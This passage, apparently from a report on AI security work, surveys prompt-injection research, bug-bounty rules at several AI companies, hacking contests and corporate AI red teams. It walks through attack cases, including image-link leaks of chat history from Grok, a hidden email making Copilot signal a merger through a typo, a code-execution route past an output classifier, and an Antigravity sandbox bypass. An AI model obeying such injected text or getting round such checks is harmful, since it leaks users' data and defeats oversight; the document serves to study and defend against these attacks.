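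Training a model to resist attacks can protect it against only a narrow range of them. MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences, is a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks from a fixed collection succeeded against it 2 per cent of the time, but the search program succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training worked better, but protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

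Still, some models in the study were harder to attack than others. With no added defence, the search program succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75 per cent of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Successful attacks typically took 13 queries against Gemini and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. That difference matters to a company that watches its logs for failed attempts, as David C advises. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

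It is reasonable to ask a vendor whether it has fixed a missing permission check, but when the fix is more training, the answer is rarely a plain yes or no. A security specialist who understands training will therefore ask what kinds of attack the vendor trained against, and whether anyone has since attacked the finished model with new ones.

### Do real attackers need any of this?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had concentrated on sophisticated attacks while real attackers used simple ones. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that real attackers guess.

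Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that used a deep-learning detector to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector had returned uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. They reported that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When they examined a small share of the rest, they found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

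In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

The phishing data consisted of pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it may have missed the best gradient attacks, which would have made the detector confident that a malicious page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing on one slide, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

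*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) accepts much of the argument and applies it to another kind of detector, systems that look for intruders in network traffic. An outsider can't see the weights of such a system and normally can't send it test queries either. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little there to justify their drawbacks.

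*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the same objection for malware. It assumes that an attacker without gradients would search in a similar way, but choose changes at random and keep whichever worked best. If that is right, gradients mainly reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs, and a defender who has made them useless still has to worry about attackers willing to make more guesses.

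Microsoft's AI red team reached a similar conclusion from its work on 100 products. One of its published lessons is that nobody needs to compute gradients to break an AI system. The human attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* and Samoilenko's discovery of the image-link flaw in ChatGPT also support this.

The sceptics are right that finding and demonstrating flaws in a product takes little machine-learning knowledge. A tester needs to know that a model can treat data as instructions, that its answers vary, and that rewording an attack often helps. A good web tester can learn this in weeks, and the rest of the job is mostly finding out what the product can read and do. Engineers who set an agent's permissions also need little machine-learning knowledge, because a well-designed limit holds whatever the model outputs.

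The sceptics' argument is much weaker when someone has to decide whether a defence works. One successful attack is enough to show that it doesn't, but a tester who finds none has to say how hard they tried and how large the remaining risk could be. That takes statistics and some skill in designing adaptive attacks. Most security specialists could learn the statistics quickly, since the calculations above need only school mathematics, but learning which attack a particular defence is likely to miss takes longer.

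People who build detectors, study poisoning or train models to resist attack need a proper education in machine learning. Gradients matter most to them and to anyone who tests a model with public weights. An attacker can also download such a model and query it any number of times without a company noticing.

### What machine-learning engineers lacked

Machine-learning engineers also had gaps in their knowledge. Kakkad and colleagues cite a study of 72 practitioners that found low awareness of security and privacy threats because practitioners put making the system work first. They also cite a study based on 21 interviews, whose title quotes a participant's explanation, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy".

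Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 had worked with single prompts and only three with longer conversations. Single prompts suit datasets because researchers can run thousands and count the failures. But a dataset of offensive requests, however large, would not have revealed Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat, which needed a web page, a conversation containing something private, and a browser that loaded images automatically.

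Logging is another example. Companies routinely log important events and send the records to a central system, where security staff look for signs of an intruder. Kumar and colleagues found that machine-learning systems gave those staff almost nothing to look at. The researchers asked developers to identify the important events in their systems, run known attacks to check that they left traces, and send the records to the tools that security teams already used. This requires no new research, but developers have to know what an investigator will want to see months later.

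Even specialists in adversarial machine learning had neglected their own field's lesson that a defence should be tested with attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues consider language-model defences worse tested than image defences were a decade earlier, because so few researchers did this. They trace part of the problem to the field's success with images, where a program that needed little computation could break a defence better than any person. Researchers expected such programs to work as well on language models, but there they were slow and needed a lot of computation, and expert humans regularly beat them.

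Nasr and colleagues therefore think that testing these defences is more like computer security, where experts often write an attack by hand for one target. They advise researchers to try to break their own defences manually and to make it easy for other people to try. A professional surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues suggested "hiring attackers to attempt to break the system".

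## Bug bounties and contests as paid routes into the work

When a hunter sends a report to a bug-bounty programme, the company's staff check that the product is in scope, reproduce the flaw, look for earlier reports of it and rate its severity. Payment depends mostly on the flaw's severity and type.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has a typical price list. A critical flaw that lets an attacker run code earns up to $30,000, while critical cross-site scripting earns up to $8,000. A report missing some required information earns a tenth as much. If a flaw fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest applicable award.

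Bug bounties work well when everyone agrees on what counts as a broken product. As tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out, a login page either checks a password correctly or it doesn't, but the specification for an AI feature may require little more than a helpful response. A hunter who gets an unhelpful response may have found something the model has always done and the company can't fix.

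A bounty report normally leads to a fix, but prompt injection has no complete fix. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one malicious prompt barely protects users, since researchers often find another the same day. On this view, private reporting can do harm, because customers think the danger has passed when a company announces a "fix".

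The same attack can also work on one run and fail on the next, so a triager may try a genuine one several times without reproducing it. And the company that receives the report may not have made the model. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and tells hunters in its rules to report flaws in those models to OpenAI. Microsoft still pays for some prompt injections, but the hunter has to show what Copilot allowed the attacker to do.

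### OpenAI and Microsoft set their terms

OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme on Bugcrowd in April 2023. According to TechTarget, it generally paid $200 to $6,500 for a flaw, with a maximum of $20,000. The rules excluded most of what people were then doing to ChatGPT. The content of prompts and responses was "strictly out of scope", as quoted by The Verge. OpenAI's reason was that safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (Bizz Buzz, 2023).

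That described jailbreaks fairly, but the same rule could easily discourage someone like Samoilenko. His image-link attack on ChatGPT also consisted of a prompt and a response, although the harm came from the browser.

In August 2023, Microsoft began by adding AI flaws to its "bug bar", the scale its engineers use to rate the severity of vulnerabilities (Microsoft, 2023). On this scale, a prompt injection is critical if it steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue. The prompt injection entry cites Greshake's paper and Rehberger's work, so Microsoft had used outside researchers' findings to decide which flaws it would pay other outsiders to find.

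Microsoft launched its Bing AI bounty on 12 October 2023, with rewards of $2,000 to $15,000. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, it covered attempts to get past Bing Chat's restrictions on its own behaviour, which made it more generous to jailbreakers than OpenAI's rules. Microsoft later permanently doubled its Copilot awards for a research challenge, and in February 2025 it began paying for moderate-severity flaws too. The current rules exclude attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions and any prompt injection that affects only the attacker.

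Prompt injection is still one of the lower-paid categories on Microsoft's list. It falls under "inference manipulation", which pays at most $8,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $12,000 for critical information disclosure. Since Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, a hunter who uses an injection to steal data has good reason to document the theft thoroughly. Microsoft decides which category applies, but a report that shows only a chatbot following an attacker's instructions gives it no reason to choose the better-paid one.

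### Google and Anthropic

Google (2023) published its criteria for AI bug reports on 26 October, as a table showing which attacks were in scope. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim couldn't see it and it changed something in their account, or if a tool used the model's answer to make decisions that affected the victim. Jailbreaks and false statements in the user's own session were out of scope, as were problems Google already knew about. Rewards in the wider programme ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*.

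Google ran these AI rewards as part of its programme for abuse risks. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature and needs protections against large-scale exploitation. The description of an abuse risk fits prompt injection fairly well, because an assistant has to read strangers' emails to summarise them. But bug hunters found the arrangement confusing. Two Google managers later admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

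Google therefore created a separate bounty programme for AI, which *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced on 6 October 2025. The programme sets rewards by what the attacker achieves. Particle News reports a base award of up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" in a leading product, up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data and up to $5,000 for helping a phishing attack. Bonuses for quality and novelty could raise a single payment to $30,000. Qualifying attacks include an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home.

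Anthropic's best-known bounties were for jailbreaks. In August 2024 it announced an invitation-only programme with HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safety rules across many topics. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for one that could beat a new set of classifiers. But Willison reports that Anthropic paid nothing to the researcher who made Claude spell out a user's name by following links, saying its own staff had already found the flaw.

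### From excluded content to the 50 per cent rule

OpenAI had changed its position considerably by 25 March 2026, when it opened a second public programme for safety and abuse. The programme accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, provided the attack works at least 50 per cent of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500, for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem with a clear recommendation for reducing it.

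The 50 per cent rule gives hunters and triagers a shared measure and keeps staff from spending a long time on a fluke. But it also excludes attacks that would be serious in practice. If a malicious email works 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people can expect about 300 successes. The announcement also doesn't specify the number of attempts, and that number matters when an attack's success rate is near the threshold. If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, a triager who tries the attack ten times has about a 38 per cent chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

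OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but a private, invitation-only programme pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat the company's safeguards on biology. In 2026 OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000, several times the maximum for hijacking an agent. OpenAI sets a fixed biosafety challenge in advance that the jailbreak has to defeat, which avoids arguments over what counts as broken.

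Most AI companies had much vaguer rules than these four. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors chosen from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. Of these, 36 per cent offered no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI issues in their policies. About 40 per cent ran a paid bounty programme. Where policies dealt with particular AI flaws, prompt injection was in scope 71 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for jailbreaks and 17 per cent for hallucinations.

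Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024. Most incidents concerned harmful content, which companies rarely pay hunters to find. This suggests that a hunter who depended on bounties would learn to look for data theft before offensive answers. The comparison doesn't show that the companies were paying for the wrong things, because the database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who notice an offensive answer more easily than a silent theft of data.

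### "Informational"

A published scope doesn't settle whether a particular report deserves payment, or even a reply. In late 2024 xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports on Grok as "Informational". The most serious one concerned the familiar image link, and *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* explains why he and xAI disagreed about it.

Grok's website blocked the attack, but the iPhone app loaded images from any server. Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could make the app send the user's earlier chat messages to him. xAI first said it couldn't reproduce this. A few weeks later his original demonstration stopped working, and he found a way around whatever had changed. Three volunteers then tried the new version on their own accounts, and it leaked data on the first attempt each time. xAI replied that the flaw had no practical impact.

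Rehberger accepted that the severity was debatable, but he couldn't see how leaking someone's messages and IP address was not a vulnerability. By then the leak had become more useful to an attacker, because xAI had started adding the user's name, account handle and region to the text Grok received.

One or two days after he published, xAI changed the app so that the first image address in an attack no longer contained the chat history or username. The app still loaded images from strangers' servers, and a separate Grok app released in January 2025 had the same weakness. The timing of the first change seems unlikely to be a coincidence. If xAI was responding to the post, publicity led to a partial fix within two days, after several weeks of correspondence had failed to produce one.

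Researchers at Adversa AI had a similar experience. According to Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*, they reported another Grok flaw on 3 June 2026, received an acknowledgement and then heard nothing. They never formally reported a related problem in Google's Gemini, because Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks. They had used the same method to obtain Gemini's hidden instructions, so the exclusion may have kept a useful report from Google, along with many useless ones.

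### Known issues in Antigravity

The dispute with Google was about Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in coding agent, which Google released in November 2025. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of an earlier product, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf that May, and he wanted to know whether Google had fixed them.

Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems. Injected text could make the agent run an attacker's program. The agent followed instructions written in characters that people can't see, and it could use connected tools without asking the user. It could also leak private files through web requests or through image links, and both of these flaws came from Windsurf.

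Another researcher, p1njc70r, had reported the image link days earlier and said Google flagged it as intended behaviour. Google then listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection on a public page of known issues it was working to fix. Willison noted that the listing made these issues ineligible for a bounty.

Bounty programmes reasonably refuse to pay for known issues, because a company gains little from a second report of a flaw it has already found, and hunters could otherwise copy each other's reports. Google published this exclusion in 2023, before it released Antigravity. But Rehberger says Google began documenting the issues in Antigravity only after researchers started to report them. He guessed that the product's release had caught Google's security team off guard, but said he couldn't tell from outside why the flaws were there.

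The list helped users by letting them read about the risk, but it also meant that bug hunters might earn nothing for several weeks of work on a new product's most obvious weaknesses, even serious ones.

Google did pay a bounty for a later injection attack on Antigravity. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that the security company Pillar Security found a way around Secure Mode, the strictest setting. Secure Mode was supposed to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, but one file-searching tool ran before the setting could check it. An attacker could use injected text to run code through that tool. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February.

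The article doesn't explain why this report qualified. The most likely reason is that Google had promised a specific limit and Pillar showed that it failed. Google's engineers could correct the order of the checks without making Gemini immune to prompt injection, so the flaw was much more like an ordinary software bug than a weakness in the model.

### Thacker and Miessler

Thacker, the bounty hunter who wrote the 2023 primer for engineers, proposed that hunters stop calling most of these flaws prompt injection. Thacker (2025) argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95 per cent of cases the injection only delivers the attack, and the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next. He had previously treated prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right, and wrote that he had changed his mind.

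His examples all use an assistant that reads email. A hidden instruction makes the assistant leak private data through an image link in the first example, by sending an email in the second, and by fetching a web page with the data in the address in the third. Each flaw needs its own repair, because restricting images doesn't stop outgoing email, and requiring approval for outgoing email doesn't stop web requests.

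Some programme managers saw "Prompt Injection" in several report titles and closed all but the first as duplicates. Thacker says this was costing him and his friends money. He advises hunters to name the actual bug in the title, for instance "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", and asks managers to look for the root cause before merging reports.

The rule would probably also cost hunters some rewards. If an application loads images from any server, a hunter might exploit this first through an email and then through a calendar invitation. By Thacker's reasoning, those are two routes to one flaw, so the second report is a duplicate. His interest in being paid therefore doesn't discredit the argument, though the 95 per cent is an estimate from his own experience rather than a count.

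Thacker makes an exception for systems whose judgement is the product, where he agrees that prompt injection is the vulnerability. For example, if a company uses a model to read its security logs and raise alerts, an attacker who gets text into the logs might cause the model to miss a break-in. Removing the model's tools wouldn't help, because the missing alert is the harm, and having a person check every log entry would make the model pointless.

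His friend Daniel Miessler replied the next day in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which has its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Nobody calls SQL injection just a delivery mechanism, although the damage depends on what is in the database. In both cases a system confuses instructions with data, so he thinks both should be called vulnerabilities.

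Miessler also worries that if engineers accept that models will always confuse instructions with data, they may stop looking for a design that prevents it. Similarly, the Pope has to go near crowds to do his job, but his guards should still count this as a vulnerability, because then somebody may think of a safer way to do it. Miessler says he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a solution was near, and that Altman thought it would take a fundamental advance in computer science.

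The comparison is less useful for bounties, because a hunter who reports SQL injection gives the company a specific line of code to change. But Miessler is right that an engineering team should keep the underlying weakness on its list of risks, because each new tool the team gives the model may create another way to exploit that weakness.

Miessler and Thacker largely agree on what a bounty should reward. Miessler agrees that hunters who submit an injection without showing how an attacker could use it cause trouble for the people who read the reports. He thinks bounty programmes should require a specific attack and impact, because they exist to deal with specific, urgent problems. Thacker's naming rule is clearly better for this purpose, and Google's 2025 price list already follows much the same logic.

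The rule also makes severity easier to assess. Intigriti, a European bounty platform, says ordinary CVSS scoring works when an injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, but not when the chatbot gives biased or offensive answers, because that harm isn't technical.

### How much work there was

HackerOne's figures for 2025 suggest that demand was rising quickly. *AI and LLM Security Testing for Bug Bounties*, a guide for hunters, reports that over 1,100 HackerOne programmes had AI in scope, up 270 per cent in a year. According to tianpan.co, valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210 per cent and prompt injection findings by 540 per cent.

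The 270 per cent increase means there were 3.7 times as many programmes with AI in scope, up from roughly 300. Valid AI reports grew only 3.1-fold, so the average programme received about 16 per cent fewer. Prompt injection findings grew 6.4-fold, which is about 1.7 times as many per programme. Companies were therefore adding AI to their scopes faster than hunters were finding AI flaws overall, while hunters turned increasingly to prompt injection. Some of that shift may only reflect how hunters labelled their reports, which is Thacker's complaint.

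HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell bounty programmes, so they benefit when customers believe that AI needs more testing. Percentage increases also look impressive when the starting number is small, and a programme with AI in scope may receive no AI reports. The guide for hunters tells readers they are "leaving money on the table" if they don't test AI features, and claims that most bounty hunters have not started. That claim is meant as encouragement, but if it is even roughly true, the move into AI was still far from complete in 2026.

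TechRadar reports that Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI products in the two years to October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the first total includes those rewards, nearly all the money went to people Google had invited to the event.

AI was also a small part of Google's bounty spending, which exceeded $17 million in 2025. The Tokyo event paid roughly $5,700 per report filed, while a June event on cloud computing paid about $12,300. An experienced hunter who cared only about money could reasonably have stayed with cloud services. Microsoft ran similar events, and in one it added a prompt injection bonus to its normal awards.

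By 2026, AI was also making bounty programmes harder to run. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes an industry struggling with AI-written reports, and notes that the Internet Bug Bounty, which serves many organisations, had paused submissions. Triagers with long queues have less time to retry a prompt injection that fails the first time.

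### Contests for anyone with a keyboard

Contests removed most of the obstacles that bounty hunters face. The organisers chose the target and defined success, so entrants didn't have to persuade a vendor that a flaw mattered. Entrants could also usually try as often as they liked.

The HackAPrompt contest ran online in May and June 2023. Entrants worked through ten increasingly difficult levels, trying to make a model produce a fixed phrase when the developer's prompt told it to do something else. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' paper, reports about 2,800 participants from more than 50 countries and over 600,000 prompts against three models.

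The success rate was 7.7 per cent for prompts entrants tried in the practice area and 83.2 per cent for those they formally submitted, because they submitted what had already worked. The lower figure better reflects how often a typical attempt succeeded, but it includes careless guesses and many small variations of the same idea.

That August, the AI Village at DEF CON 31 let visitors attack chat models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions. The challenges ranged from extracting a hidden credit-card number to getting a model to state false facts about geography or politics, so only some resembled computer security. According to the organisers' report, 2,244 people took part in more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 15 per cent of these as successful. A newcomer could learn in one session that polite, persistent questions sometimes get past a model's rules, but not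 how to gain access to someone else's inbox.

In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, moved closer to that kind of attack with a competition it ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Entrants attacked 22 agents in 44 simulated workplaces, trying to make them reveal private data or carry out forbidden payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attempts. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, a little over 3 per cent, and most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks included both instructions typed directly to the agent and text hidden in material it read, so the 3 per cent rate does not measure indirect injection alone.

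These success rates can't be ranked because the contests used different models and goals and counted different things. DEF CON counted conversations, which might contain many messages, while HackAPrompt and Gray Swan counted individual attempts.

Little is known about who the entrants were. The DEF CON organisers tried to bring in community college students and people who would not normally attend a hacker convention, so the crowd there was probably more varied than a typical security team. HackAPrompt and Gray Swan accepted anyone who registered online. The headline results don't separate penetration testers, machine-learning researchers and people with no experience in either field, so we can't tell from the number of participants how many were security specialists changing fields or beginners entering one.

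### Whether the money made specialists

Contest prizes were too small to support many people. Gray Swan offered $171,800, or about $86 per participant. The competition that Nasr and colleagues used to test defences offered less than $40 per participant. Organisers don't divide prizes equally, so a few winners may have earned enough to justify several weeks of work. Everyone else got practice, a place on a leaderboard or the fun of tricking a model.

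A leaderboard position can help someone get hired, especially someone without a degree or previous job in security. But a high score mainly shows that a person can write persuasive text for a model in a prepared test. Rehberger's work on Bing Chat and Grok also required him to find an unguarded way to get data out of the product, demonstrate the harm on his own account and argue with the vendor. Contest entrants who wanted to make a living from bounties would still have had to learn most of these skills.

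Bounties are more likely than contests to have produced lasting specialists, because a hunter can return every month to new products and be paid for applying what they learned from the last one. The scope rules also favoured people who already knew web security. Since 2023 Microsoft and Google have paid for injections that harm other users and refused those that only make the chatbot say something embarrassing, and experienced testers have practised demonstrating that kind of harm for years. Thacker's career shows that a hunter could work on AI flaws full-time, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and gave up.

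Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reserved some of their best-paid work for invitation-only events, so a good public report could lead to more money later. This helps people who have already succeeded stay in the field, but it does less for someone with no track record.

Nobody appears to have tracked what entrants in these contests did next. The platforms could answer much of this from their own records by counting how many people who filed a first AI report in 2023 or 2024 were still filing them a year later, and how many had reported ordinary web flaws before. HackerOne's growth figures count programmes and reports, which could rise just as fast if a few hundred established hunters filed nearly all the reports.

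## Dedicated teams at technology companies and AI laboratories

Bounty hunters usually test products that are already on sale, and they choose which ones, so a company that wants each AI product attacked before release has to employ testers or pay a supplier. Microsoft employed a team for this four years before prompt injection was named. NVIDIA and Google described their teams in 2023, and by 2025 OpenAI was advertising jobs specifically in agent security.

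### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, building on its existing red-team work. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on the machine-learning models of the time. Evasion attacks come from adversarial machine learning, so the team needed some knowledge of both that field and security well before ChatGPT.

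Microsoft also tried to bring other security staff into the subject. In October 2020, it worked with MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, to release a similar catalogue for attacks on machine learning. Microsoft dates Counterfit, its tool for attacking models, to the same year, and in 2021 it published a framework for assessing the security of AI systems.

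In 2021 the team still spent most of its time on application security. After Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 and began connecting language models to tools, databases and outside content across its products, the team had many more products to test and more ways to attack each one. A growing part of its operations was "responsible AI" work, Microsoft's term for testing whether a system produces hateful, biased or otherwise harmful output. The team also continued to look for data theft, leaked credentials and ways to run code.

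Some of the newer operations are very different from a penetration test. In one, testers checked whether an image generator followed gender stereotypes by asking for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In another, testers played users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. This work can require reading a lot of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want teams to let testers step away from it and to support their mental health.

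Between 2021 and October 2024 the team completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. SC Media breaks these down as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three-quarters were applications or parts of applications. Testers of these need to understand how software fits together at least as much as how a model learns.

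Most of the work seems to have come late in that period. In *AIRT Wrapped*, a 2024 conference talk, Bryan counted about 100 systems tested in a single year, or roughly two a week. DIGIT reports 67 operations in 2024, though the two figures may be counts of different things. Bryan also said the team had doubled in size that year, but he gave no headcount. The 26 names on Bullwinkel's paper are only a rough guide, because co-authors of a company paper may come from different teams.

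### Careers and skills

Pete Bryan, who leads work on the team, has spent his career in cybersecurity. He tracked attackers, responded to break-ins and led a research group for Sentinel, Microsoft's product for detecting intruders. According to NVIDIA's *Will Pearce*, Pearce was a senior consultant at the firm Silent Break Security, then led a red team for machine learning in Microsoft's cloud business, and then became a researcher on NVIDIA's AI Red Team. Both men had long experience of security before they ran teams that attacked AI, though not everyone who worked for them necessarily had the same background.

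Bryan divides AI red teaming into three kinds, which need different skills. "Full stack" testing covers the model, the application, the storage and the underlying machines, and relies on traditional security skills. "Adversarial ML" uses the methods of that research field. He calls the third kind "prompt injection", but he means testing a system's inputs and outputs, mostly for harmful content, with testers from a broad range of backgrounds.

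That label is confusing, because indirect prompt injection, which he calls the team's favourite attack, requires a good understanding of the whole product. In his example, an attacker wants to know whether two companies are about to merge. The attacker sends an employee an email with a hidden instruction, which the employee's Copilot reads while summarising the message. Copilot searches the mailbox for mentions of the merger and, if it finds one, misspells the closing line of the reply it drafts. The employee sends the reply without noticing the typo, and the attacker learns from the typo that the merger is real.

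A list of approved image domains would not stop this attack, because the information leaves in an ordinary email that the victim has looked at and chosen to send.

Another of Bryan's examples combines a jailbreak with code execution. An assistant has a memory feature, and a classifier checks its answers. The attacker gets the assistant to put its stored prompts in a variable, then write and run a program that posts the variable to an outside server. The prompts don't have to appear in an answer, where the classifier could find them. A tester who knew only jailbreaks might have stopped when the classifier blocked the first answer.

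### Finding flaws and fixing them

Microsoft's AI Red Team identifies risks but leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the staff and budget for them. For example, after the red team showed that a malicious file could exploit an outdated video program in one product, the people running the service installed a secure version and isolated it from the network.

This division works well when the fix is as clear as that one, but a product team that receives a report of indirect prompt injection may have to remove a tool, ask users for more approvals or accept the risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in its input. A red team can demonstrate this on a finished product, but only the designers can decide what the model reads.

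The team sometimes works with developers for longer, as it did on Phi-3, Microsoft's family of small language models. Over several rounds, testers attacked the models, developers trained them to resist, and testers attacked again. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, because a fix can introduce new risks. Bryan counted hundreds of findings in his year, but neither he nor Bullwinkel and colleagues report how many the product teams fixed.

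### NVIDIA and Google in 2023

NVIDIA makes most of its money from AI chips, but it also builds models and AI software. *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, June 2023) described a team of offensive-security professionals and data scientists who assessed the company's machine-learning systems. It described the team as part of information security, working under the same risk and compliance rules as other security staff.

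Pearce and Lucas considered how to divide the work by skill. Existing red teams could map a target and look for technical flaws, responsible AI teams could deal with harm and abuse, and machine-learning researchers could test the models. But NVIDIA preferred to put these people on the same team or on neighbouring ones, because they learned from each other. The evidence for this, which comes from the company itself, was that red-team members had co-authored academic papers and data scientists had received credit for CVEs.

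Prompt injection already gave data scientists and penetration testers a reason to work together. Some developers were passing a model's output straight to a Python command that runs whatever text it receives, so an attacker who controlled the output could run code on the developer's machine. The data scientists could explain why the model might obey injected text, and a penetration tester would immediately recognise the careless use of the command.

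That August, NVIDIA ran a two-day course at Black Hat for security professionals. NVIDIA said that many security teams had to evaluate AI products without the skills to do so. Kumar and colleagues had found much the same in 2020. NVIDIA could hire data scientists to work with its red team, but most companies sending staff to the course probably could not.

The team has since written more and more about agents. Of the 16 posts on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page from December 2024 to July 2026, eight have agents or agentic systems in their titles. They cover sandboxes, coding tools and instructions hidden in the files that tell coding agents how to behave. A September 2025 post argues that CVE numbers should be assigned to applications and software frameworks, not to models, which is close to Thacker's view of where the bug usually lies. The team still publishes on machine learning. A January 2026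 post updates evasion attacks for models that interpret images, and a May post covers making small models write better commands.

A month after NVIDIA, Google described its team in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023). Fabian, who ran Google's red teams, and Crisp wrote that the company had long had a security red team whose members imitated everyone from government spies to disgruntled employees. They wrote that it had now formed a separate AI Red Team, closely tied to the older one but with expertise in AI.

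One of the main jobs of Google's AI Red Team was to test whether published attacks worked against real Google products. This testing was needed because an attack that looks harmless in a laboratory can do serious harm in a product with access to private data, while other published attacks may not work outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, supplied the team with research on new attacks, and Google's threat-intelligence staff supplied information about what real attackers were doing.

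Fabian and Crisp listed six types of attack to simulate, with prompt attacks first. They warned that some of the red team's findings had no simple fix. They considered traditional red teams a good start but said these teams would need AI specialists as attacks became more complex.

Google shared the testing between this team and other groups. Fabian and Crisp used "red teaming" for a full simulation of an attacker with a goal, and "adversarial testing" for narrower work, such as looking for prompts that produce bad output. They expected the engineers who built a product to do its adversarial testing. According to Google, a separate group in Trust & Safety tested for abuse. A prompt injection could therefore concern different groups, depending on whether it stole data, helped a spammer or only produced a rude answer.

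Google's later publications on prompt injection came from researchers as well as security staff. Google employees helped design CaMeL, and Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. Both drew on research skills that a traditional red team would not normally have.

### OpenAI advertises for agent security

OpenAI had a named team for agents by 1 September 2025, when a copy of its job advertisement *Security Engineer, Agent Security* was online. The advertisement described a team that would design policies and controls to protect the company's most important assets, including customers' data, from the risks of agents. The new engineer would do defensive work, helping to build those controls.

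OpenAI also wanted to hire people to attack its agents. Its job listing *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* was for a "principal" engineer, a senior grade for engineers who don't manage a department. In a version from October 2025, OpenAI said the engineer would continuously test products such as Codex, its coding agent, and Operator, an agent that used a web browser. The engineer would also push for the flaws to be fixed, unlike Microsoft's red team, which hands its findings to others.

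A related OpenAI job advertisement asked for at least seven years of hands-on red-team work, or equivalent achievements, and deep expertise in attacking technology companies. It also asked for experience of testing AI systems and of finding, exploiting and mitigating flaws such as prompt injection, data leaks and confused deputies. Prompt injection was too new in 2025 for anyone to have worked on it for seven years, so OpenAI was looking for established attackers who had added AI to their skills, as Rehberger had.

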